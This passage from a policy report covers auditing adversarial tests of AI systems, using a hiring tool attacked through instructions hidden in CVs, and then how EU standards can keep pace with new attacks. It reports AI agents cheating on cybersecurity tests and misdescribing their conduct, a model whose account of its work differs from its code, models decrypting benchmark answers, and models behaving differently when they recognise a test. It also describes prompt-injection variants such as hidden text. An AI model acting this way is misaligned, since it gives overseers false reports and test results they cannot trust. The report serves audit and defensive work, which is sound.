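The provider must sign and date its threat model and limits before the search begins. Because anyone can backdate a document, the auditor should look for a date the provider doesn't control, such as the date of an email that sent the document to an outsider, and check that it is earlier than the first attempt in the log. An edited threat model is as suspicious as an edited limit, because a provider that gets bad results against a persistent applicant could narrow the threat model afterwards to people who copy a trick from the internet.

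Rules also change for good reasons between tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. When a provider changes a threshold, the auditor should apply both the old and the new one to the latest results. If the system passes only under the new one, the auditor should examine the reasons for the change as closely as the test.

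A threshold fixed in advance is of limited use if nobody can tell when a system has crossed it. A rule that the system fails at the thirteenth success is much easier to apply than the early-warning threshold Anthropic set for its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but, even after seeing extensive non-public data, could say only that it was plausible the models had already crossed that threshold.

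### Rerunning the attacks

Nobody can repeat the testers' ten-day search, because they improvised it, but an auditor can repeat the count of successful attacks. The auditor should rerun the 11 successes and a random sample of the failures, because the log doesn't show whether the attack always works on 11 particular CVs and never on the rest, or works on any CV about 1.1% of the time. If the auditor reruns the 11 successes once, all of them will succeed again in the first case, while in the second there is an 89% chance that none will.

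A rerun of the 989 failed attacks would probably produce about 11 new successes, even if the provider of the second system could argue that the original successful attacks don't reproduce or that it has fixed them.

Princeton researchers found similar variation in AI agents, so in March 2026 they asked NIST to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs across 14 models, with five runs of each task. The same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail or act differently. The researchers recommend reporting how much the results for each task vary from run to run, which would distinguish the two hiring systems.

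The paper also reports that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. It describes these findings as preliminary, and the models are now old. Still, a provider that switches to a model with better average scores can't assume that its earlier adversarial test results still apply.

Five reruns can reveal large differences but not small ones, because an attack that works 20% of the time will fail all five about a third of the time. The auditor can learn more from the total. If the auditor reruns 200 CVs chosen at random from the count, about two attacks should succeed. If seven succeed, the auditor should look for a difference in settings before suspecting fraud, since a gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time if nothing had changed.

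If a supplier has withdrawn the tested model, an auditor can check the calculations in the record but cannot confirm the results by repeating the tests. A standard should therefore require providers to keep the tested version working, or have their suppliers do so, for as long as the product is on sale.

### Whether the repair covers the class of attack

If the file records a failed count followed by a pass, the auditor traces each successful attack to a change in the system and then to a new test. A provider might have added the sentence used in the attack to a list of banned phrases, which would block only that sentence.

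To test the repair, the auditor can write variants of the attack that the provider hasn't seen. The instruction might appear in tiny grey type instead of white, in the document's hidden properties, in Portuguese, or as a polite note to the recruiter. If any variant works, the repair was too narrow. If 20 independent variants all fail, the success rate for variants of that kind is below about 14% with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence, but far better than retesting the old sentence.

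The auditor should also run ordinary CVs through the repaired system. A filter that rejects every document containing white text would stop the attack, but it would also reject applicants whose CV template has white headings on a dark background.

If a weakness has no known fix, the file should name the person who accepted the remaining risk and describe the safeguards in place. An entry of "risk accepted" with no name or reason is a bad sign.

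### Looking for what isn't in the file

A provider can leave out an embarrassing finding without falsifying anything else, so the auditor needs records that the provider created for other purposes, such as computing bills. The clause calls for five runs of each CV without the hidden instruction and one with it, so a count of 1,000 CVs takes at least 6,000 rankings, and somewhat more in practice because the testers discard CVs that already rank too high. If the server recorded 18,000 rankings that week, the provider may have run the count three times and kept the best result.

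Gaps in the numbering of incident reports can reveal that some were deleted. The auditor should also talk to the testers without the provider present and ask which of their findings don't appear in the report.

### A plausible conclusion with weak support

METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August report shows how to judge a file whose conclusion may be right for reasons other than those it gives. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that "low" was the best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

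The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not check raw logs. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

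An auditor should give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the evidence for it. A finding that a system is safe because it isn't very capable holds only until the next upgrade, while one that relies on a filter holds until someone changes the filter or finds a way around it. A buyer who sees only a "pass" can't tell which of these applies.

A critical verdict can also lead the provider to improve the file. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published its original review, its updated review and an account of the differences. If an auditor publishes only the final review, readers can't tell how much of the argument the provider added after the auditor objected.

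### Problems that a tidy record can hide

#### Testers who stop early

An auditor can judge the testers' effort better from the log of attempts than from timesheets, which may show ten working days for a tester who ran out of ideas on the second. Because a program can easily fill the other eight days with rewordings, the auditor can group the attempts by idea and note when each idea first appeared. The auditor can also look for leads that nobody followed up. If one sentence lifted a CV from 120th place to 14th and nobody tried to improve it, the testers probably weren't trying very hard.

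When AI agents do the testing, they may break the rules to get a result. The UK AI Security Institute ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks in which the model had to find a hidden "flag". *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five took banned shortcuts, in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). Some searched the web for answers or got round the limits of the test environment. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept an agent's own summary of how it broke into a system.

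#### Graders that miss harmful answers

Suppose a program grades 1,000 chatbot answers and marks 10 as harmful. The auditor has someone read 100 of the other 990 without seeing the grades. If the reader finds two harmful answers, the program probably missed about 20 in all, and the true total is closer to 30 than 10. Even if the reader finds none, the program could have missed as many as 29, at 95% confidence. A sample of 100 can expose a bad grading program, but it is too small to confirm a low failure rate.

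Errors in the answer key also distort test results. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in a customer-service benchmark. When they removed the affected tasks, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures, because the faulty key had marked correct, confident answers as wrong.

The researchers also had a language model check complete transcripts against written rules and quote the evidence for each violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores alone wouldn't have shown.

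A system's account of its own work can also mislead someone reading the transcript. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating and suspecting a bug in the grader, because the account given by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model sounded so honest. But the numbers the model described differed from those in its code. The auditor should compare what the system wrote about its work with what it did.

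#### Test items seen in training

A model's training data may have included the test questions or their answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks (64) in HCAST, a set METR uses to measure what agents can do, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of those 64 are among the 97 tasks in METR's best-known benchmark.

Encrypting a test's answers doesn't always keep the model from reading them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-research test and decrypted the answers.

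Test items that leaked into a model's training data make the model look more capable than it is in a test of dangerous abilities, which errs on the side of caution, but they make it look safer than it is in a test of refusals. To check for this, the auditor can have a small set of new items written after the model's training ended and compare the scores. If a chatbot refuses 99% of the old requests and 80% of equally difficult new ones, the provider should report the 80%.

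#### Models that recognise the test

Recent models often notice that they are in a test, and some act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal states during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages don't measure how many results were wrong. As cheema complains, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

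In a small experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when one added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

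The effect can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

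*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Neo Research found this awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. An auditor can search the reasoning for such remarks, but finding none proves little, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

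It would be better to ask for paired runs that present the same situation with and without signs of a test. About 35 runs of each kind would detect a fall from 34% to 7% four times out of five. Detecting a fall from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400 of each, so a provider that reports "no significant difference" after 50 has ruled out only a large effect. Where privacy law allows, the auditor can also compare test results with logs from real use. For the hiring system, a simple precaution is to vary the templates and surnames in the invented CVs.

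None of these checks can prove that a model would behave the same way unobserved. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's February assessment of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 mainly over evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### A checklist

| Question | Evidence | Usual sign of trouble |
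|---|---|---|
| Is the tested version the one on sale? | Hashes, settings, list of tools, live check of the filter | The log gives only a product name |
| Did the threat model and pass rule come first? | A dated copy held by an outsider | Edits after the first attempt |
| Does the result reproduce? | Reruns of the successes and of randomly chosen failures | The provider reran only the successes |
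| Did the repair cover the class of attack? | Unseen variants, ordinary inputs | A new entry on a list of banned phrases |
| Is anything missing? | Computing bills, report numbers, private interviews | Far more runs on the server than in the log |
| Did the testers use their time? | Dates on which new ideas appeared | Rewordings after the second day, unexplored leads |
| Did the grader miss anything? | Blind reading of answers graded safe | Nobody measured the grader's errors |
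| Had the model seen the items? | Scores on newly written items | A much worse score on the new ones |
| Did the model recognise the test? | Paired runs, reasoning, comparison with real use | "No effect" from a few dozen runs |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Each claim matched to a result | The system is safe for a reason the file doesn't give |

### What to publish and what to show only to regulators

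A complete log of successful attacks also shows attackers how to carry them out. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Those two reasons call for different treatment. Publishing a sentence that manipulated a hiring system is mostly safe once every customer has the repaired version, but instructions for a weapon stay dangerous. Commercial secrets may be worth protecting, but they don't justify hiding how often the attacks succeeded.

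A provider can usually publish the threat model, the attack budget, the pass rule, the number of attempts and the success rate for each broad class of attack, and the remaining weaknesses. It can withhold the wording of the attacks. If nobody can repair a weakness, even naming the class of attack may help attackers find it, so the auditor should agree to a vaguer description.

Readers also need to know how much the missing material matters. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews, and marked the conclusions that rested on them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated in one sentence that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A standard could require a statement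 like this in every public summary, which would add almost no work.

Such a statement doesn't replace a second opinion. In its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If only the provider and one auditor have seen the evidence, nobody else can tell whether they interpreted it correctly.

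A regulator is the obvious second reader, and the AI Act already gives the AI Office and notified bodies powers to demand evidence. But a regulator that collected every provider's working attacks would become an attractive target for hackers. The attacks could stay on the provider's computers, where the regulator's staff would read the full log and rerun a sample. The provider could give the regulator a hash of the log on the day testing ends, so that the regulator could detect any later change. The regulator should also see every passage the provider withheld from the public and the reason for withholding it. If the provider expects to fix the weakness that an attack exploits, it should also set a date for reconsidering whether to withhold the passage.

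## Keeping the standard current as models and attacks change

A provider can pass an audit and still sell a vulnerable system if attackers have found new methods since the committee wrote the standard. Drafters have several ways to update a standard between editions, but EU law makes some of them unattractive because it ties the presumption of conformity to one dated edition. The most workable option is probably a fixed edition that requires providers to keep looking for new attacks, and a separate list of attacks that is updated on a published timetable.

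### Six years against fourteen months

A European standard that supports a law takes 6.1 years on average from the Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) quotes this figure from a Commission evaluation to answer complaints that a standard takes eight years. Drafting accounts for 3.1 years when the text is European from the start.

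Getting a finished standard cited took another 1.2 years. CEN and CENELEC took 0.3 years to offer the text to the Commission, because they sent standards in quarterly batches, and the Commission took 0.9 years to cite it. The two organisations now offer each standard as soon as they publish it, and the Commission's citation time fell to 0.7 years in 2026.

AI models have changed much faster than standards can be written. In July 2025 the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. An average European standard takes at least five times as long to produce as the time between those two scores.

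Models have also improved quickly on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability. A model first took over the institute's small, weakly defended test network in April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. About as much time passed between the two results as the Commission now takes to cite a finished standard.

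Both results suggest which parts of a testing standard will become outdated, though neither shows that a hidden sentence in a CV works better than it used to. The clause for hiring software measures the attacker's effort in working days, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into the hardest network was $168. A real attack would cost more, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model extra access. Even so, ten days of human effort will look modest once an applicant can rent a capable program for a few hundred dollars.

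### Why a better edition may bring no benefit

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (European Parliament and Council, 2012) governs how the EU requests and cites standards. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the presumption of conformity depends on the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and that reference includes a year, as in EN 18286:2026.

Suppose the Commission cites the cybersecurity standard in April 2027. A year later, researchers discover that instructions hidden in an applicant's photograph fool most hiring systems. The committee works quickly and publishes a better edition in early 2029. Until the Commission cites the new edition, following it does not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the 2027 edition keeps that presumption even if it never tests photographs.

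A provider can follow both editions if the new one only adds tests. If the new edition replaces a test, the provider has to run the outdated test as well or give up part of the presumption. Many legal departments would follow only the old edition.

Even after citing the new edition, the Commission can let the old one remain in effect for a while. RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard* reports a five-year transition for makers of medical devices. That may be reasonable for changing the symbols on millions of packages, but it would be far too long for updating a list of attacks.

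The Commission can also restrict or withdraw the reference to an outdated standard. This removes the presumption of conformity even from careful providers, without replacing it, so the Commission is unlikely to do it whenever somebody publishes a new attack.

### Ways to update a standard between editions

#### A fixed core and a separate list

The standard could require testers to try every attack on a list kept in a separate document, using the version in force on the day the search begins. After the discovery about photographs, whoever keeps the list would add an entry. The definition of a successful attack, the 1,000 attempts and the rule that the system fails at the thirteenth success would stay the same.

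The EU already does something similar for smartcards and other security products. Its certification scheme for them has an annex of "state-of-the-art documents" that explain how to carry out evaluations. In August 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that it would update five of these documents and add five more, and took comments for two months. Two of the updates concern "attack potential", a score for how difficult an attack is, based on the time, skill, knowledge and equipment it needs. A standard for AI could use the same kind of score to describe attackers.

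The annex is part of a regulation, so changing it changes the law, though the Commission can do this without going back to the European Parliament. A list of attacks attached to a harmonised standard would not have that status. Testing against attacks added to the list would be good practice, but it would not extend the presumption of conformity unless the Official Journal also cited the new list.

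Lists of attacks also tend to grow, because nobody wants to be blamed for removing an attack that somebody uses soon afterward. Testers may eventually spend most of their ten days on attacks that stopped working years ago. Each entry should therefore lapse after a fixed time, perhaps two years, unless the keeper renews it.

#### References to the latest version

Under the drafting rules of ISO and IEC, a reference with a year means that edition only, while a reference without a year means the latest one. Texas law takes the second approach by referring to the most recent version of a NIST profile. The requirement then changes as soon as the other body publishes a new version, with no further work by the drafter.

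The disadvantage is that the people who approved the first document have not seen later versions of the second. The Commission reviews a harmonised standard before citing it, and an undated reference would let part of the content change after that review, so the Commission generally expects dated ones. Renumbering can also make a reference unclear. When NIST renumbered its catalogue of attacks in November 2026, anyone whose contract asked for the latest edition of "AI 100-2" had to work out whether the new document counted.

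A provider could also stop conforming the day a new edition is published. A drafter can avoid this by referring to the latest edition that is at least six months old when testing begins, which would always give providers six months' warning.

#### "State of the art", with a date

A duty to follow the state of the art needs no updating, but it leaves a provider guessing whose practice counts. The drafter can make it easier to audit by asking for a dated record of what the provider looked at:

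> No more than 30 days before the search begins, the provider shall check the sources named in its threat model for new attacks on comparable systems. It shall list every attack it finds and state whether it will try the attack and why.

An auditor can check the same sources for the same dates and fail a provider that missed a prominent attack. A provider could still name only obscure sources, so the standard should list a few that every provider has to check, such as NIST's catalogue and the model supplier's security notices.

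#### Tests triggered by an event

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Publishing a new attack does not modify the system, so this rule does not require a provider to reassess it, even after others learn how to defeat it. The draft cybersecurity standard has a heading on "life cycle triggers", which could fill this gap if the triggers include events outside the system.

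If every event required the whole test, the cost would rise quickly. The search in the hiring clause takes 20 person-days. A provider that changes its language model every two months would spend 120 person-days a year on searches alone, more than half of one employee's working time. It would be cheaper to match the test to the event:

- **A new model.** The testers repeat the whole search and count, because any of their earlier results may have changed.
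- **A new tool**, such as the ability to open links in a CV. The testers search for attacks that use the tool, then run a count with the best one.
- **A published attack.** The testers try it in 150 CVs, and a single success leads to a full count of 1,000.

If the published attack works 2% of the time, 150 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If it works 0.5% of the time, the short test will still lead to a full count about 53% of the time, and the system will almost certainly pass that count. This false alarm is tolerable because the count mostly takes computing time rather than the human work the search requires.

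Requiring new tests whenever a product changes can discourage improvement. If adding a filter means another 20 person-days of testing, the provider may decide that the old version is good enough. The AI Act's high-risk duties already favour unchanged systems that were on the market before those duties began to apply, and a standard shouldn't add to the incentive to leave systems unchanged.

#### Expiry dates

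An expiry date also applies to providers that don't change their systems. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for systems tied to the products in Annex I and four years for the uses in Annex III. Hiring software rarely has such a certificate, because its providers assess it themselves. The testing clause would therefore have to set its own limit, for example by letting a provider rely on a test result for only twelve months.

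A simple model helps in choosing the period. Suppose new kinds of attack that would beat the system appear at random, once a year on average. The chance that at least one has appeared *t* years after the test is 1 − e⁻ᵗ:

| Age of the test | Chance that it misses a newer successful attack |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% |
| 6 months | 39% |
| 1 year | 63% |
| 4 years | 98% |

The rate of one such attack a year is a guess, and a committee would need incident reports to estimate it. But unless these attacks are much rarer than that, a four-year certificate is weak evidence of the system's resistance in the fourth year. The drawback of expiry dates is that a provider must pay for a new test even if neither its product nor the known attacks have changed.

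#### Short-lived specifications

ISO and IEC normally review a technical specification within three years, compared with five for a full standard. A technical specification also needs less agreement, so a committee can replace it sooner. The format would suit a document on attack methods, where three-year-old advice may be worse than none. In the EU, however, following a technical specification brings no presumption of conformity.

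#### Hidden and rotating test items

An outside body could keep a secret set of attacks and replace some of them every few months. The standard would fix the procedure and the pass mark, and the body could add new attacks without anyone amending the text. Unlike the question banks that China's standard requires, the set would be hidden from providers.

Repeated testing gradually exposes a secret set of attacks. Suppose the body holds 500 attacks and draws 100 at random for each test. A provider that runs the test on its own computers can save everything its system receives, and after five tests it will have seen about two-thirds of the set (1 − 0.8⁵). The body must therefore run the tests on its own computers, as NIST plans to do in its evaluation programme, or replace attacks as quickly as the tests expose them.

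Rotating attacks makes results harder to compare, because a lower score in June may only mean that the June attacks were stronger. Keeping some attacks from one round to the next helps, but the reused attacks are the most likely to leak. The body could publish each attack after retiring it, so that outsiders can at least judge the quality of past tests.

#### What fits inside a dated edition

| Device | What starts the update | Main cost | Fits a dated citation? |
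|---|---|---|---|
| Separate list | The keeper adds an attack | The keeper decides how hard the test is | Only if the Official Journal cites the list too |
| Reference to the latest version | Another body publishes | Nobody reviews the change beforehand | Generally not |
| Dated "state of the art" record | The provider prepares a test | Disputes over what it should have found | Yes |
| Retest after an event | A new model, tool or attack | Providers may avoid useful changes | Yes |
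| Expiry date | The calendar | Testing when nothing has changed | Yes |
| Technical specification | A scheduled review | No presumption of conformity | No |
| Hidden, rotating items | The keeper replaces items | Outsiders can't check the current ones | Probably, if the edition fixes the procedure |

The mechanisms best suited to keeping the standard current specify a procedure. For example, a 2027 edition can require the provider to check for new attacks every year and try those it finds, since the edition can't describe attacks invented in 2028.

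### How FIPS 140 stayed in use for 25 years

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with Canada's cybersecurity centre, issues the certificates. The programme's published schedule for replacing the second edition with the third ran as follows:

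| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2001 | NIST issues FIPS 140-2 |
| 22 March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approves FIPS 140-3 |
| 22 September 2020 | Testing under FIPS 140-3 begins |
| April 2022 | The programme has stopped taking new modules under FIPS 140-2 |
| 21 September 2026 | Last day on which a FIPS 140-2 certificate can be active |

Almost 18 years passed between FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3. FIPS 140-2 remained usable because NIST kept the fast-changing material in separate documents. Annexes listed the approved algorithms, and the Implementation Guidance set out how laboratories should interpret the requirements. The programme could revise both without issuing a new standard.

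Triple-DES, an old encryption method, shows how the system worked. In August 2016 researchers published Sweet32, a practical attack on ciphers of this type. NIST first limited how much data anyone could encrypt with one Triple-DES key, then disallowed the use of Triple-DES for new encryption after 31 December 2023. This gave manufacturers years of notice, but seven years from attack to ban would be much too long when the attack is a trick that job applicants can copy from a website.

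FIPS 140-3 takes most of its requirements from the 2012 edition of an ISO/IEC standard, and it continued to refer to that edition after ISO and IEC published a new one in 2025. NIST replaced the ISO/IEC annexes with its own documents, so it can still update the lists they contain. Separate lists can be updated quickly, but only if somebody does the work. One list was supposed to contain tests for attacks that read secrets from a chip's power consumption or radiation. For years after testing began, the programme's guidance described those requirements as still undefined.

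The programme also retires old certificates sensibly, by moving them to a "historical" list without declaring the modules unsafe. Agencies can keep using such a module in an existing system if they accept the risk, but shouldn't choose it for a new one. A buyer of hiring software would benefit from the same distinction between a system that failed and one that passed an outdated test.

Repairs are the harder problem because a certificate covers a particular version of a module, so when a manufacturer fixes a security flaw, the repaired version is uncertified. Validation has often taken more than a year, and customers who must buy certified products may have to keep the flawed version in the meantime. The programme created a shorter procedure for changes that fix published vulnerabilities. An AI standard needs one as well, because AI systems change far more often than encryption chips. It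 could let a provider replace a vulnerable version immediately and complete the retest within, say, 30 days. The provider would have to show that the repair stops the known attack, and a new product would still have to pass testing before going on sale.

### The Commission's October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), which reproduces the Dutch government's paper on the proposal, gives its number as COM(2026) 780. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) lists limited adaptation to fast-moving technology, particularly software, as one of the present system's problems. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal.

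The Commission estimates that its measures would together cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main ones:

- clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests
- "interim deliverables", which companies could use to support conformity before the full standard is ready
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the official European bodies, under conditions
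- contributions from other standards organisations when the work is urgent or highly specialised
- common specifications as a "targeted fallback"
- free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories

Four years would still be more than three times as long as FrontierMath's hardest tier took to go from almost unsolved to almost solved. Even that target would be hard to meet without faster drafting. If drafting still took 3.1 years and citation 0.7, only about ten weeks would remain for the Commission to prepare its request and for the standards bodies to accept it. The sum is rough because those averages come from different sets of standards. Still, deadlines alone probably won't save two years, since JTC 21 missed the ones it had for its AI standards.

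Interim deliverables matter most for adversarial testing. If a short document on attack methods could bring a legal benefit while the committee worked on the full standard, providers would have a reason to follow current advice. Much depends on the exact legal effect, because supporting conformity could mean anything from a full presumption of conformity to evidence that an authority may consider. The proposal would help much less if a committee could issue an interim document only before the first edition, because the standard would still need new attack methods afterwards.

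Specifications written outside standards committees could help with the shortage of testing methods, because researchers may write a good attack protocol years before a committee does. The safeguards would have to cover who wrote the specification and who profits from it.

In its sponsored statement *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the small-business association SMEunited argues that the proposal risks limiting smaller firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation.

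The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and may change it. The duties on hiring systems begin in December 2027, so drafters shouldn't assume the new rules will be in force by then.

#### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act provides a fallback called common specifications. These are technical rules that the Commission adopts through an implementing act, which doesn't need a vote in the European Parliament. Departing from them is harder than departing from a harmonised standard, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

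The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has requested a standard and the request has failed, for instance because the standards bodies refused it or missed the deadline. The Official Journal must also not have cited a standard covering the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect it to do so within a reasonable time.

This last condition makes common specifications nearly useless for keeping a standard current. They can fill a gap where no standard exists, but once the Official Journal has cited a testing standard, the Commission can't use them to add new attacks until it withdraws that reference. The Commission also can't use them yet for general-purpose models, because it hasn't requested a standard for those. The new regulation would be more useful here if it let a common specification supplement an outdated standard on a narrow subject for a limited time.

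DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wants to keep the conditions for common specifications strict, accepting them only as a fallback that can't grow into a parallel system. That would protect companies from having two sets of official rules, but it would also leave them with outdated rules whenever a committee is slow.

Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, warns of fragmentation and uncertainty if the EU extends common specifications to more laws before reforming the system. It adds that the copyright question is unresolved. To include parts of an ISO/IEC testing method in a common specification, for example, the Commission might need permission to publish text that ISO and IEC sell. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* notes that in January 2025 the Commission linked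 common specifications to competitiveness for the first time, so their use may well expand.

### Do living documents escape scrutiny?

Adding an attack to a list can make the test much harder without a parliamentary debate, an enquiry or a vote by national members. The usual final vote has already been dropped for the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to Anjinho's inquiry, had commissioned a paper in which an outside lawyer argued that standardisation must respect the rule of law, including transparency and the right to participate. A list that a few experts can change in an afternoon would be harder to defend on those grounds than a standard that takes six years.

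Frequent changes also create uncertainty for those who have to comply. A small company may budget for one test a year, run it in October, and learn in November that the list has grown by 30 attacks. If an authority later judges that test by the November list, the company has a legal problem even though it followed the list in force when it tested.

These objections apply more to an uncontrolled list than to updating itself. A fixed edition is easier to scrutinise when it is published, but nobody has to defend it again as it goes out of date. It doesn't protect providers from surprises either, because Article 15 of the AI Act still requires a resilient system, and an authority can challenge the presumption of conformity when customers are plainly suffering attacks that the standard doesn't cover. The applicants who lose jobs to cheats also have an interest, and a stable but useless test doesn't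 help them.

The amount of scrutiny can depend on what is changing. A new pass mark decides how much harm is acceptable, so it should go through the full procedure. Adding a known attack to a list mostly records a fact about the world, and a short comment period should be enough. The rules for the list might read:

> The keeper shall publish each proposed entry, with reasons, at least 30 days before adopting it, and shall name the employer of everyone who decides on it. A new entry applies to searches that begin at least three months after its adoption. If an attack is already causing harm, the keeper may apply the entry immediately for up to six months. The keeper may not change a pass mark or the definition of a successful attack. An entry lapses after two years unless the keeper renews it.

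Under these rules, the October test remains valid until its normal expiry date, and the company has three months to plan for the new attacks. The rules require naming employers because red-teaming firms profit from a long list and providers from a short one. The openness the European Ombudsman wants for full standards matters at least as much for these lists.

The emergency rule is the easiest to abuse. A keeper could avoid comment periods by calling every new attack an emergency, so the standard should cap the number of emergency entries in a year or require a public authority to confirm each one. A cap would cause problems in a year with many real emergencies. Confirmation is probably better, as long as the authority has someone who can answer within a few days.
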